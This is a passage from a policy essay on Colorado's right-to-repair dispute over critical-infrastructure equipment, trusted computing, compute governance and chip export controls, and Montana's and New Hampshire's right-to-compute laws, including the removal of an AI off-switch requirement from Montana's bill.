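Lee testified at greater length against a broad repair bill in Maine, arguing that foreign governments were already attacking critical infrastructure and that giving technical information to unvetted people would provide a "blueprint" for further attacks. Cisco trains and vets its own repair partners, but the Maine bill would have required it to supply anyone who claimed to need the information for a repair. Lee complained that the bill put "the rights of a single equipment owner" ahead of "the collective security of the entire network".

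The most serious argument in the dispute is that a repair manual for one hospital's switch could reveal a flaw in every other hospital's switches. A hospital can accept the risk of a bad repair to its own switch, but it can't accept the risk of that disclosure on the other hospitals' behalf.

But Lee also warned about forced disclosure of source code, encryption keys and tools for bypassing security. Colorado's law already lets manufacturers withhold source code, trade secrets and any tool that would override privacy or anti-theft protections. Lee said in Maine that exceptions like these were not enough in practice, though he did not describe a case in which they had failed. With Colorado's exceptions, manufacturers mostly have to share diagrams, diagnostic tools and software for installing parts. A diagram might still help an attacker, but to make that argument Cisco would have had to explain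 how.

The trade groups stressed that these systems depend closely on one another. Edmonson wrote in an article for TechNet, a technology trade group, that a single vulnerability in such a system can have much broader consequences. The Consumer Technology Association noted that Colorado had already exempted emergency communications equipment and some energy infrastructure, and argued that the same reasoning applied to the networks that connect them.

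#### What the other states exempt

The Consumer Technology Association also told legislators that Colorado was the only one of the nine states to include critical infrastructure technology. Snyder made the same point in the Senate. Texas and Kansas exempt such equipment by name, using the same federal definition as Colorado's bill.

The comparison is less informative than it seems, because those laws cover only products sold to individuals for personal or household use. A power company's switches would fall outside them even without the exemption. The law firm Reed Smith says the Texas legislature took a "belt-and-suspenders approach" by excluding many devices that the law probably would not have covered anyway. New York had excluded business equipment at the governor's request. Colorado was unusual mainly because it gave businesses a right to repair.

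Agreement among legislatures also does not show that the danger is real. The same companies and trade groups lobby in many states, and a legislature may accept an exemption to pass the rest of a bill. The trade group would have had a better argument if it had compared network security in Colorado with that in other places, but the law had been in force for less than four months, so hardly anybody could have made that comparison yet.

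#### The same switch in two buildings

Chad MacDonald, who runs a one-person IT company and works for several county jails, told legislators that the bill reflected a misunderstanding of the equipment. Jails, hospitals and 911 call centers often use the same off-the-shelf routers, switches and backup batteries as schools and small offices. He wrote that a network switch works the same way whether it connects a law firm or an emergency dispatcher. Under the bill, replacing a failed power supply might be routine work in one building but unauthorized in another.

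Jake Blough, a retired repairman, made the same argument in The Denver Gazette's *Proposal exempting some IT equipment from ‘right-to-repair’ law fails*. He said a water department uses the same router as Kohl's and Barnes & Noble, and that an elementary school could lose the right to repair its own server because a power plant used the same model for its accounts.

This contradicts Lee's claim that the equipment is fundamentally different, but each side chose examples that suited it. Specialized machines control parts of the power grid, and ordinary servers run a power plant's accounts. An exemption based on intended use covers both. iFixit urged legislators to list specialized products instead, which would have protected the grid equipment without affecting the school. In its other exemptions, Colorado had already listed specific products, such as game consoles and quantum computers.

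Todd Bone, a consultant who spent decades repairing government data centers, suspected that Cisco benefited from the vagueness of "critical infrastructure." He pointed out that Cisco's marketing uses the term for anything important to a customer's operations, while the federal definition covers only systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on the country. Bone's former company had repaired Cisco routers on Navy ships after Cisco declared them obsolete. He had an interest in outside repair, and Cisco, which sells service contracts, had an interest in limiting it.

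#### Whether secrecy protects anything

Cryptographers have long held that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key. Several witnesses applied this principle to repair. Wayne Seltzer, who founded a repair clinic in Boulder, wrote that a product is not secure if someone can defeat its security by reading the repair manual. Another witness doubted that much was still secret, since foreign adversaries could buy the equipment themselves.

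Danny Katz of CoPIRG, a Colorado consumer group, argued in The Colorado Sun (2026) that a repairer should be able to replace a server's failed fan. He said many manufacturers install software that stops the server from communicating with the new fan, so the repairer needs a tool to make the server accept it. If a hacker could use the same tool to take over the server, Katz said, the manufacturer had designed it badly.

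The principle works better for new products than for old ones. Secrecy is a poor main defense, but it can still slow an attacker down, and some badly designed equipment will stay in use for decades. A water utility cannot redesign its controllers, even if they should have been safer. Seltzer recognized this and said he would reluctantly accept exemptions for a specific list of products that a repair manual might make vulnerable, provided manufacturers then improved them.

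Billy Rios, a security researcher, told the House committee that hackers work quickly and remotely, not by reverse-engineering the parts of one machine. Rios and other security specialists wrote in Secure Repairs' *Open Letter To Colorado Senators* that the bill's security justification was "not backed by any data or facts". They cited an April 7 federal alert about Iranian hackers who had searched the internet for devices with flawed manufacturer software, default passwords or no passwords.

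The alert shows that attackers had an easier way in, but it can't show that repair information would never help them. Someone has to find a software flaw before anyone can exploit it remotely, and studying the device is one way to find one. Representative Anthony Hartsook, a Republican who sponsored the bill in the House and had worked on critical infrastructure at the Pentagon, argued that adversaries learn how to fix a system and then use that knowledge to break into it. Still, a government with a hacking program can buy a router and take it apart, so a repair manual would matter most to less capable attackers.

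Opponents also said that restricting repair was itself dangerous. Rios argued in KUNC's *State lawmakers stand up for Colorado’s landmark Right to Repair consumer protections* (2026) that a utility under attack has to act fast and that its own staff are responsible for securing the equipment. Andrew Brandt, another security researcher, said that small companies often can't afford to replace a faulty firewall, so they keep using it in an unsafe state.

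Matt Berninger, a former Navy cryptologic officer, thought that attackers had always exploited flaws faster than manufacturers could fix them, and that AI had made this worse by letting many more people write attacks. If the bill passed, he thought, an operator might have to choose between fixing a dangerous bug and waiting for the manufacturer's permission. But his point about AI also supports the other side, because AI could help an unskilled attacker use a technical manual.

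#### The amendment and the votes

The Senate amended the bill on April 16 by a vote of 35–0, then passed it 22–13, with 11 Democrats and two Republicans opposed. The amended text let the attorney general adopt rules for reviewing exemptions. The attorney general would have to consider whether a product was really intended for critical infrastructure, and whether companies sold it under business or government contracts rather than in ordinary shops.

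The amendment answered part of Rossmann's objection, since a laptop on sale in every electronics store would have been harder to exempt. But neither test depended on whether access to repair information would make the product less secure, and an office switch sold only through business contracts might have passed both. The bill also presumed that equipment was exempt while the attorney general reviewed it, without requiring manufacturers to produce any evidence of danger. It gave manufacturers, but not owners or repair shops, an express right to appeal the decision.

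Representative Chad Clifford, a Democrat and the bill's other House sponsor, defended it before the House State, Civic, Military, and Veterans Affairs Committee on April 27. Clifford said he had supported the repair laws and was not trying to create loopholes. He wanted exemptions to be available for equipment in government service or critical infrastructure, and thought the law covered some things that "we may still need to keep secret". The committee adopted without objection one of the five further amendments he had described.

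The committee then rejected the bill by 4 votes to 7, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-090* (2026). Three Republicans and four Democrats voted no. It immediately voted to postpone the bill indefinitely, which killed it for the year. Members commented before they voted, but the summary does not give their reasons. The vote could reflect doubts about the security case, the breadth of the definition or the cost to schools and small businesses.

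Representative Brianna Titone, who sponsored all three of Colorado's repair laws, said manufacturers were trying to protect millions of dollars in extra income. Governor Jared Polis supports the laws but has acknowledged, according to KUNC, that they may need more exceptions, including for critical infrastructure.

### Enforcement and security incidents

States have done little to enforce these laws. At the end of August 2026, Techdirt's Karl Bode wrote that he had yet to see a state enforce any part of one, though some were four or five years old and many companies appeared to be breaking them. Techdirt's *Companies Are Simply Ignoring Many New State ‘Right To Repair’ Laws* (2024) made a similar complaint.

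The first known lawsuits came from a private company. Techdirt's *Colorado Sees First Lawsuit Under ‘Right To Repair’ Law* (2026) reported that Acme Revival, which connects customers with repair technicians, sued three manufacturers under Colorado's law in August 2026. They were Toast (restaurant payment terminals), Owl Labs (meeting cameras) and Blackmagic Design (film cameras). Acme alleges that it could not finish some repairs because Toast would not provide what they required.

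A repair business could not bring such a case in Texas, Connecticut or Kansas, where only the attorney general can enforce the law. In Kansas the attorney general must give a manufacturer 30 days' notice and cannot sue if the manufacturer fixes the problem in that time. In Hohfeld's terms, shops in these three states have a weaker claim than shops in Colorado, because they depend on an official to enforce the manufacturer's duty. Texas and Kansas also give manufacturers up to a year after a product's first sale in the state to supply parts, tools and manuals.

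Supporters of SB26-090 described attackers who might misuse repair information, but neither their letters nor the reported testimony named a security incident that began with it. This is some evidence against the risk, since Cisco and the trade groups had every reason to mention such an incident. But it is weak evidence about the effects of the state laws, because manufacturers have supplied less access than the laws require and Colorado's has been in force for less than a year. Bone's work is more informative because outside companies have repaired sensitive government equipment for decades, and nobody in the reported testimony traced an attack to them. However, those companies worked under contracts with customers who could choose whom to trust.

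## Controls on computing power and who controls the chip, 2002 to 2026

In the early 2000s, Microsoft, Intel, IBM, HP and AMD promoted a chip for personal computers, under the name trusted computing, as a protection against viruses and thieves. The chip could also let outsiders reject the programs on a computer, and programmers were arguing about it long before Oregon stopped phone makers from using software to reject replacement parts.

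### Trusted computing and Owner Override

Few people objected to the chip's ability to keep secret keys where a virus could not copy them. The dispute was about remote attestation, which lets one computer prove to another what software it is running. Schoen (2003) explained the steps in *Trusted Computing*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The hardware computes a hash of the computer's software and puts it in a signed certificate. The owner can send the certificate to a bank, for example, which checks the hash against those of software it accepts. If a virus has altered a program, the hash changes, and the bank can refuse to send private data.

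The hash changes in the same way if the owner alters the program on purpose. Microsoft's MSN website briefly refused to serve people who used other companies' browsers, and they got in by setting their browsers to identify themselves as Microsoft's. That trick would fail with attestation. Schoen complained that the design sometimes treated the owner as "just another attacker or adversary".

The Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson predicted in *‘Trusted Computing’ Frequently Asked Questions* (2003) that software companies would use trusted computing to lock in customers and that governments would use it to delete documents remotely. He wrote that whoever controlled the infrastructure "will acquire a huge amount of power".

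In *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA*, IBM researcher David Safford (2002) had already answered an earlier version of Anderson's criticism. He wrote that the chip could not control which programs ran, that owners could turn it off, and that its designers had not tried to make it resist attacks by its owner. He thought that condemning the chip because film studios might use it was like banning encryption because terrorists might. Safford was right about the chip IBM was selling, but Anderson was mostly worried about what other companies would build around it. If a bank required a certificate, for example, being able to turn the chip off would be little help to the bank's customers.

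Schoen's remedy was Owner Override, which he had sketched in Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* (2002). An owner sitting at the computer could make it send a certificate describing any software they liked. A virus could not do this, so the bank would still detect changes that the owner didn't know about. A post on a Princeton blog, *Fixing Trusted Computing*, concluded that the idea kept most of the security benefits. Schoen acknowledged that game companies could no longer use attestation to catch cheats, and that nobody could send data to a stranger's computer and control what the stranger did with it. He reported in *Give TCPA an Owner Override* that the companies resisted the idea.

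Security chips of this kind are now common. Windows 11 requires one, and some online games will not run without one. But owners of personal computers can still install almost any program, so the worst of Anderson's predictions have not come true on those machines.

### Doctorow's warning

The novelist and campaigner Cory Doctorow made a broader argument in a 2011 talk, *The Coming War on General Computation*. He said engineers don't know how to build a computer that runs every program except the ones somebody dislikes, and the nearest they can get is one with hidden software that overrules its owner. He thought legislators missed this because they saw a computer as being like a car, which still works if they ban hands-free phones in it. Doctorow thought it was more like a wheel. Legislators sensibly don't try to redesign the wheel to stop bank robbers from driving away, because nobody knows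 how to make one that is useless only to criminals.

Doctorow expected copyright to be only the first fight. He thought worries about self-driving cars, gene sequencers and 3D-printed gun parts would bring far more powerful interests into later ones. He admitted that some programs would frighten even him, but predicted that bans would fail, as bans on copying had.

Part of Doctorow's prediction came true within four years, when carmakers and the EPA urged the Copyright Office to keep owners out of their cars' software. But he was confident that bans would fail because he was thinking of copyright, where a pirate needs only an ordinary computer. Training a leading AI model, by contrast, takes thousands of specialized chips. Limiting the number of chips also avoids the problem he described, since nobody has to identify the forbidden program, but it would stop a weather forecaster as readily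 as an AI developer.

### Why researchers chose compute

In February 2024, 19 researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes made the case for governing AI through its hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024). They pointed to four properties of computing power, or compute. It is detectable, because large-scale training takes thousands of chips in data centers that use a great deal of power. It is excludable, because chips are physical objects that sellers can withhold. It is quantifiable, because people can count chips and operations. Its supply is concentrated, because a handful of firms dominate the design and manufacture of AI chips and the production of the machines that print the finest circuits.

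Data, algorithms and trained models lack most of these properties, as did encryption software. Volunteers could rebuild PGP from scanned pages of its source code, but nobody can reproduce a chip factory that way.

Sastry and colleagues also warned that controls on compute could threaten privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate power. Some specialized models need little compute and could still be dangerous. They recommended leaving small-scale and non-AI computing alone, and using the controls only for risks serious enough to justify acting before any harm occurs. They disagreed about which of the tools they described were desirable.

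### Training thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model's developer. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2025, the developer of such a model has had to notify the European Commission, assess the risks and report serious incidents. A California law that took effect in January 2026 sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and requires developers to report critical safety incidents. President Biden had used 10²⁶ in a 2023 order that made companies report large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Neither the European nor the Californian law bans training above its threshold.

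A private owner with a few chips at home will not accidentally reach either the European or the Californian threshold. Nvidia's H200 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If a developer gets 40 percent of that in practice, one chip would take about 800 years to reach the European threshold. Ten thousand chips would take 29 days to reach it and about 290 days to reach California's. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, the Californian run would cost about $140 million.

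### Chip exports and cloud customers

Export controls affect many more people than thresholds do. In 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licenses to send certain advanced chips to China. A year later it extended the controls to the RTX 4090, an Nvidia graphics card sold to people who play video games. The Trump administration has since relaxed some rules. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the president agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the United States. The next month the Commerce Department began considering license applications for such chips case by case.

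A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country instead of importing them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security regulated this in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19. Exporters now need a license if they know that the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The license requirement also applies if a data center starts serving such customers after receiving the chips. Exporters and data centers must investigate who owns or controls their customers. Companies that only want to run product recommendations for a shopping site or social network are exempt.

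Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second and scores about 16,000, so the limit is about 750 chips. At the speed assumed above, 750 chips would take a little over a year to reach the European training threshold. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days to get a license. The department is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and could still change the rule.

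The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. A Malaysian company that has never dealt with China therefore faces a licensing requirement that an American company in Malaysia can avoid. The rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that the government never enforced. That system would also have controlled the export of some model weights.

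In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one of them trains a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the proposal when Biden left office. The November rule is narrower because it depends on where the customer has its headquarters.

### Checking where a chip is

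Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on December 3 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he did not believe Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them, and that no company could stop smuggling alone.

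CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research center, describes location verification as a key proposal for better enforcement. In one design, a server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a key locked inside the hardware and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. If the server were in Singapore and the chip had been moved to Beijing, about 4,500 kilometers away, the round trip would take at least 45 milliseconds. A smuggler could keep the chip offline, but the missing replies would be suspicious.

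The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on advanced chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called such mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia, a member of the association, seems to have been less doubtful in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026) summarizes an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, recalled Nvidia staff saying, "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

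Nvidia's later conduct supports his account. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia will require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software to verify their chips' identity and location for government audits. This requirement was Nvidia's own policy at the start of December. In mid-November, the Chip Security Act was still one of three chip bills that senators were considering adding to the annual defense bill.

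### Limits built into the chip

Other proposals would restrict what a chip can do. Sastry and colleagues describe physical limits on the connections between chips, so that nobody could join enough of them to train a very large model. They also discuss hardware that an authority could control remotely, and a system in which several parties must approve a risky training run. These remain proposals, and the closest thing to a real trial came from the 2022 export controls, which restricted chips partly by how fast they exchanged data. Nvidia responded by selling the H800 in China, a version of its leading chip with slower connections. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, and the model's performance alarmed American investors.

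A chip that stops working unless a regulator renews its license would resemble a tractor that will not restart after an emissions fault until a dealer enters a code. Deere and its dealers controlled the tractor's lock, while the manufacturer, a government or several parties together might control the chip's. The tractor's software checks whether someone with the right tools has cleared a fault, but the chip would check what its owner was doing with it, even when it worked properly. Neither owner could refuse the check and keep using the machine, whereas the owner of an early trusted-computing PC could turn off its trusted-computing chip.

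Deere's settlement with the FTC requires the company to share the key to its tractors. Sharing the key would not work for a limit on training, because the owner could use it to remove the limit. Owner Override would fail for the same reason. In proposing it, Schoen gave up the ability to trust a remote computer without trusting its owner, and regulators need that ability if they suspect the owner of smuggling. But a law could still separate repair from the limit, as state repair laws do with anti-theft locks. Lawmakers could require chip makers to supply everything a data center needs to replace a failed part, except the key to the limit.

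On-chip limits could also affect people whom training thresholds do not. A university with eight chips will never train a model above 10²⁵ operations, but if every chip of that type came with a lock, the university's chips would be locked too. The recommendation to exempt small-scale computing would therefore have to apply to the chip's design as well as the law.

### Cheaper training and powerful key holders

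Critics of thresholds say developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. DeepSeek reported that V3's final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours. At the speed assumed earlier, that is about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the European threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over three years. Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, can further reduce the compute needed.

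Defenders reply that the same improvements help the companies with the most chips, so new dangers should still appear first in the largest models. Sastry and colleagues also recommend revisiting the controls regularly. This is a good reason to watch the largest developers, but a threshold works better as a warning system than as a permanent barrier. Once a dangerous ability takes little computing power to develop, regulators can catch it only by lowering the threshold, which would also cover many more harmless developers.

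The other main objection is that remote control of chips concentrates power. Anderson compared a single point of control to making everyone use the same bank. A government that could switch off chips remotely might do so to hurt a political opponent or gain an advantage in a trade dispute, and a thief who stole the key could shut down a hospital's chips. *Keys Under Doormats* made a similar argument about police access to encrypted messages. Location data would also reveal much about customers' businesses to the chip maker.

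One reply is to divide the key so that, for example, a chip maker, a regulator and an international body must all agree before anyone can disable a chip. Sastry and colleagues add privacy-preserving technology and procedural safeguards. Dividing the key helps less if all the holders answer to the same government, and it does not by itself give an owner anyone to appeal to. A simple location check requires much less trust than a remote off switch, because a stolen signing key might let a smuggler fake a chip's location but would not let anyone shut the chip down.

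## Right-to-compute laws, 2025 to 2026

Some American legislators want to make it hard for states to control computing power. Montana was the first state to enact such a law, Senate Bill 212, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed on April 16, 2025, and which took effect immediately. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) counted 986 AI bills across the 50 states that session, but the push for state AI regulation was already slowing, partly because DeepSeek's success had made politicians worry about competition with China.

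The bill's sponsor, Republican Senator Daniel Zolnikov, thought other states were going about regulation backwards. "Let's open the door and then start restricting in a narrow, detailed way," he said, according to the Daily Montanan's *Lawmakers look to build artificial intelligence framework for Montana*.

### The act clause by clause

The preamble to the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) discusses economic growth and national security. It also acknowledges warnings from technology industry leaders that some uses of powerful computing may seriously endanger public health and safety.

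In the findings, legislators wrote that the Montana constitution's protections of property and free expression also "embody the notion of a fundamental right" to own and use technological tools, including computational resources. But this finding does not bind judges, who decide what the constitution means.

Under the main rule, government restrictions on privately owning or using computational resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This writes strict scrutiny into an ordinary statute, so the test applies even where the constitution alone would require much less.

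The rule is badly drafted, however. It describes restrictions on computing with the words "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". Legislators may have meant that every such restriction infringes those rights, or that the rule covers only restrictions that do. In the second case, the act adds little, because the constitution already protects property and expression. The findings refer to "any restrictions", which favors the broader reading.

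The definition of computational resources covers any tool, system or infrastructure, digital or analog, that helps people compute, store, send or use information. Its examples include hardware, algorithms, networks, cryptography and machine learning, but read literally it also covers non-electronic tools such as slide rules and filing cabinets.

"Government actions" include laws, ordinances, permits, tests and administrative practices, but only those of the state and its local governments. A compelling interest is one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. The act lists four examples:

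- making sure that a critical infrastructure facility controlled by AI develops a risk management policy
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes
- preventing or stopping common law nuisances, such as excessive noise, that data centers create

The act does not change patent, copyright or trade secret law, so it does not help a farmer who wants to break the software lock on a tractor. Like any state law, it cannot override federal law, so it does not affect federal chip export licenses. But a Montana version of California's training threshold would have to pass the act's test.

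### From an off switch to a written policy

The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) originally had a much stronger safety section. It would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure, such as a dam, an electric substation or an oil refinery, to have a way to switch off the AI's control and hand the facility back to people within a reasonable time. They would also have needed to have a plan for running the facility without the AI, and to review and test it every year.

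A Senate committee removed these duties in February 2025, in an amendment to Senate Bill No. 212 that Zolnikov requested. Operators now only have to "develop a risk management policy after deploying the system". The policy must be reasonable and consider a recognized framework, such as the one from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. The act sets no deadline, so a company could put an AI in charge of a dam and still be working on the policy months later. It also requires no testing and provides no penalty. The act misnumbers one of its recommended standards, citing ISO/IEC 4200 instead of 42001.

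The amendment also limited the section to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", which the act does not define. Colorado's 2024 AI law used that phrase for decisions about people, such as whether someone gets a job or a loan, so a dam operator could argue that opening a floodgate does not count. The section also exempts AI that answers questions or generates content in ordinary language, if its maker's policy forbids unlawful content. Companies build many AI agents on chatbot models, so an operator might claim that exemption too.

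In the Daily Montanan's report, Zolnikov did not explain the change. He said he wanted to avoid favoring big technology companies over open source. That is a good reason to leave a hobbyist's home computer alone, but it doesn't apply to an oil refinery.

*Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (James Madison Institute, 2025), an essay by Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, offers a better defense. Barkley argues that by referring to outside standards, the act can keep up with best practice instead of writing current technology into law. This is a fair point about detailed technical rules but a weak argument against requiring an off switch, since people will want to be able to take back control of a dam whatever software runs it.

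In *Right to compute explained*, Barkley and Chinault write that right-to-compute laws often pair broad freedom with risk policies and human oversight requirements, and that Montana's law "does exactly this". The introduced bill did require human control, but the enacted version doesn't. Operators only have to consider risk management frameworks, which may recommend human oversight.

The amendment also removed the ability to shut down AI-controlled infrastructure from the bill's list of compelling interests, and the final act lists only the risk policy. The list is not exhaustive, so a county could still require an off switch at a private refinery, but it would have to argue that this interest was compelling instead of citing the statute.

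Other changes loosened the limits on government. Under the introduced bill, only an interest in public health or safety could justify a restriction. The enacted version allows any interest of the highest order in protecting the public, which could include people's privacy or savings. Legislators also removed fees from the list of government actions, so a city could probably charge a data center a fee without meeting the test.

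### The votes and the effect so far

*2025 Capitol Tracker*, a Montana Free Press guide, records the votes (Olness and Dietrich, 2025). The Senate passed the amended bill 50–0, and a House committee approved it 20–0, with all eight of its Democrats in favor. A week later, the full House passed it 61–38, with every voting Republican in favor and Democrats opposed 38–3. Barkley's essay describes "strong bipartisan votes", which is true of the Senate but not of the final House vote.

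Montana's right-to-compute act has had no obvious effect. In 2026, the Abundance Institute and ALEC, a group that drafts bills for state legislators, held up Montana as an example to New Hampshire. Neither cited a court case under the act or a rule that it had stopped, though they would have had good reason to mention one.

The act also gives computer owners no special procedure for enforcing it, so anyone who thinks a county has broken the rule must find a way to bring an ordinary lawsuit. In *Testimony in Support of HB 1124*, Bryce Chinault of the Abundance Institute suggested that New Hampshire add a section on how citizens and businesses could dispute violations.

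The act does little to restrain the legislature, even though its definition of government actions includes laws, because a legislature can generally repeal or override an ordinary statute by passing another. If Montana later banned very large data centers, a court would probably apply the ban unless it found that the constitution itself protects computing. The act therefore mainly limits state agencies, counties and cities. The Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) fits this reading, since it is in a chapter on state agency actions affecting private property.

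Montana's legislators still proposed AI regulation, introducing 48 AI-related bills in the same session. Zolnikov cosponsored three by Representative Jill Cohenour, a Democrat, including one on health insurers' use of AI and one that would expand the penalties for sexual deepfakes. He apparently saw no conflict between these bills and the right to compute.

### ALEC's model act and New Hampshire

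The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) adopted a model Right to Compute Act in August 2025. R Street Institute's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year* describes it as essentially identical to Montana's law, so a state that copies the model starts from the weaker infrastructure section. Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026) reports that ALEC promoted the model act again that March as one of seven model AI policies.

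New Hampshire considered two versions of a right to compute. One was a proposed constitutional amendment stating that the right of individuals to use computation resources "shall not be infringed", which would have bound the legislature too. According to FastDemocracy's *Relating to the right to compute* (2025), a House committee recommended against the amendment 17–0, and the House rejected it on January 7, 2026.

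The same day, the House introduced an ordinary bill, HB 1124, with Representative Keith Ammon as lead sponsor. The New Hampshire General Court's *Relative to the right to compute* (2026) follows Montana's definitions closely but adds the state constitution's right to privacy. It also avoids Montana's drafting problem by plainly forbidding any restriction on lawful computing that fails the test. It has no section on AI-run infrastructure but lists the risk policy as a compelling interest, so the state could require such a policy, though the bill itself would not.

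Ammon had an AI tool speak at a committee hearing, which Barkley and Chinault think may have been a national first. The House Commerce and Consumer Affairs Committee backed the bill 15–0 on March 3, and the House passed it by voice vote on March 11.

Two months later the bill failed in the Senate, where the Judiciary Committee voted 5–0 to send it to interim study and the full Senate agreed by voice vote on May 14. Because 2026 was the second year of the legislature's two-year session, supporters will have to introduce a new bill to try again.

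According to the New Hampshire Senate's *Senate Journal* (2026), the committee objected to broad language that, in its view, treated all computing as speech under the First Amendment. It also feared that the compelling-interest standard would have unintended consequences for existing laws, consumer protection, local zoning and the regulation of data centers.

The complaint about speech is not quite accurate, because the bill relies on the state constitution and on property and privacy rights as well as expression. The concern about zoning is stronger. The bill counts ordinances and permits as government action, so a town that kept data centers out of a neighborhood might have to defend its zoning under strict scrutiny, the most demanding standard of review in American constitutional law.

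Most commenters opposed the bill. Cornerstone's *HB1124* (2026), a page by a New Hampshire advocacy group, counts 96 submissions against it, 11 in favor and one neutral. The commenters chose to respond, so these figures don't measure public opinion, but they contrast sharply with the House committee's unanimous vote.

Barkley and Chinault also list bills in Ohio and South Carolina. Ohio's HB 392, from Representatives Tex Fischer and Steve Demetriou, is aimed at state agencies and local governments and includes risk policies for AI-run infrastructure. South Carolina's H. 4657 has a similar infrastructure section. Neither had become law by April 21, 2026, when ALEC Action told senators in *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026) that New Hampshire would be the second state, after Montana, to enact a right-to-compute law.

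### Who wants these laws

Most backers of right-to-compute laws are free-market groups or represent technology companies. The Frontier Institute, a Montana think tank, helped get SB 212 passed. NetChoice (2026), a trade association of internet businesses, supported the New Hampshire bill and argued that compliance costs can turn well-meant regulations into bans. NetChoice often sues states over their internet laws, and strict scrutiny would make such cases easier to win.

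Americans for Prosperity's *AI Policy Reform Playbook* (2026) recommends the act as a way to attract entrepreneurs and investors. The campaign group writes that government would have to prove a "legitimate interest" in regulating computation. That phrase comes from rational-basis review, but the act requires a compelling interest.

The movement is also smaller than its list of supporters suggests. Barkley or Chinault wrote the explainer, the New Hampshire testimony and the James Madison Institute essay. The Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank, has testimony to Ohio legislators on its website that repeats a sentence from Barkley's essay almost word for word. The arguments may still be right, but their repetition by several think tanks isn't independent evidence for them.

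Supporters say they are defending ordinary people. Barkley and Chinault imagine a family that learns its home server is too powerful to run without special approval. They cite SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, as a step in that direction because it would have regulated AI models partly by the computing power used to train them. They acknowledge that its thresholds were meant to cover only the largest developers, but fear it would have set a precedent for lower ones.

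The fear of lower thresholds is reasonable, though no family's server comes close to the current ones. Chinault's stronger argument is that small firms and students find permits harder to deal with than large companies do. A legislature could address that by exempting both groups, without applying strict scrutiny to rules for the largest data centers.

### Whether AI safety rules could pass the test

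Chinault told New Hampshire legislators that the bill would make the state justify restrictions with "demonstrable harm, not speculative risk". Jake Morabito of ALEC similarly emphasized "proven threats" in *New Hampshire HB1124, relative to the right to compute* (2026). Both would rather punish harmful conduct than restrict powerful tools.

This approach suits fraud much better than it suits a pandemic. The police can find a fraudster and a court can order repayment, but if an AI model helped somebody create a dangerous virus, punishing them would not undo the deaths. A judge would surely accept that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest, though the act does not list it.

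Proving that a particular rule is necessary would be harder. Suppose Montana required safety tests before anyone trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer could argue that the state should try something milder, such as making companies report dangerous results. The state would have to show that reporting was not enough, probably without an accident to point to. A judge who followed Learned Hand's rule might accept a small chance of an enormous harm as sufficient reason for the tests. But the act requires a restriction to be "demonstrably" necessary, and a judge could take that to mean that predictions are not enough.

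Barkley answers that the act merely puts "an additional barrier" in front of regulators, who can still act if they have a good enough reason. That is true, and the barrier could usefully stop a vague rule that covers thousands of harmless businesses. But Barkley also maintains that the act only affirms an existing right, and if judges already protected computing this strongly, the act would not add a barrier.

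### Data centers and the voters

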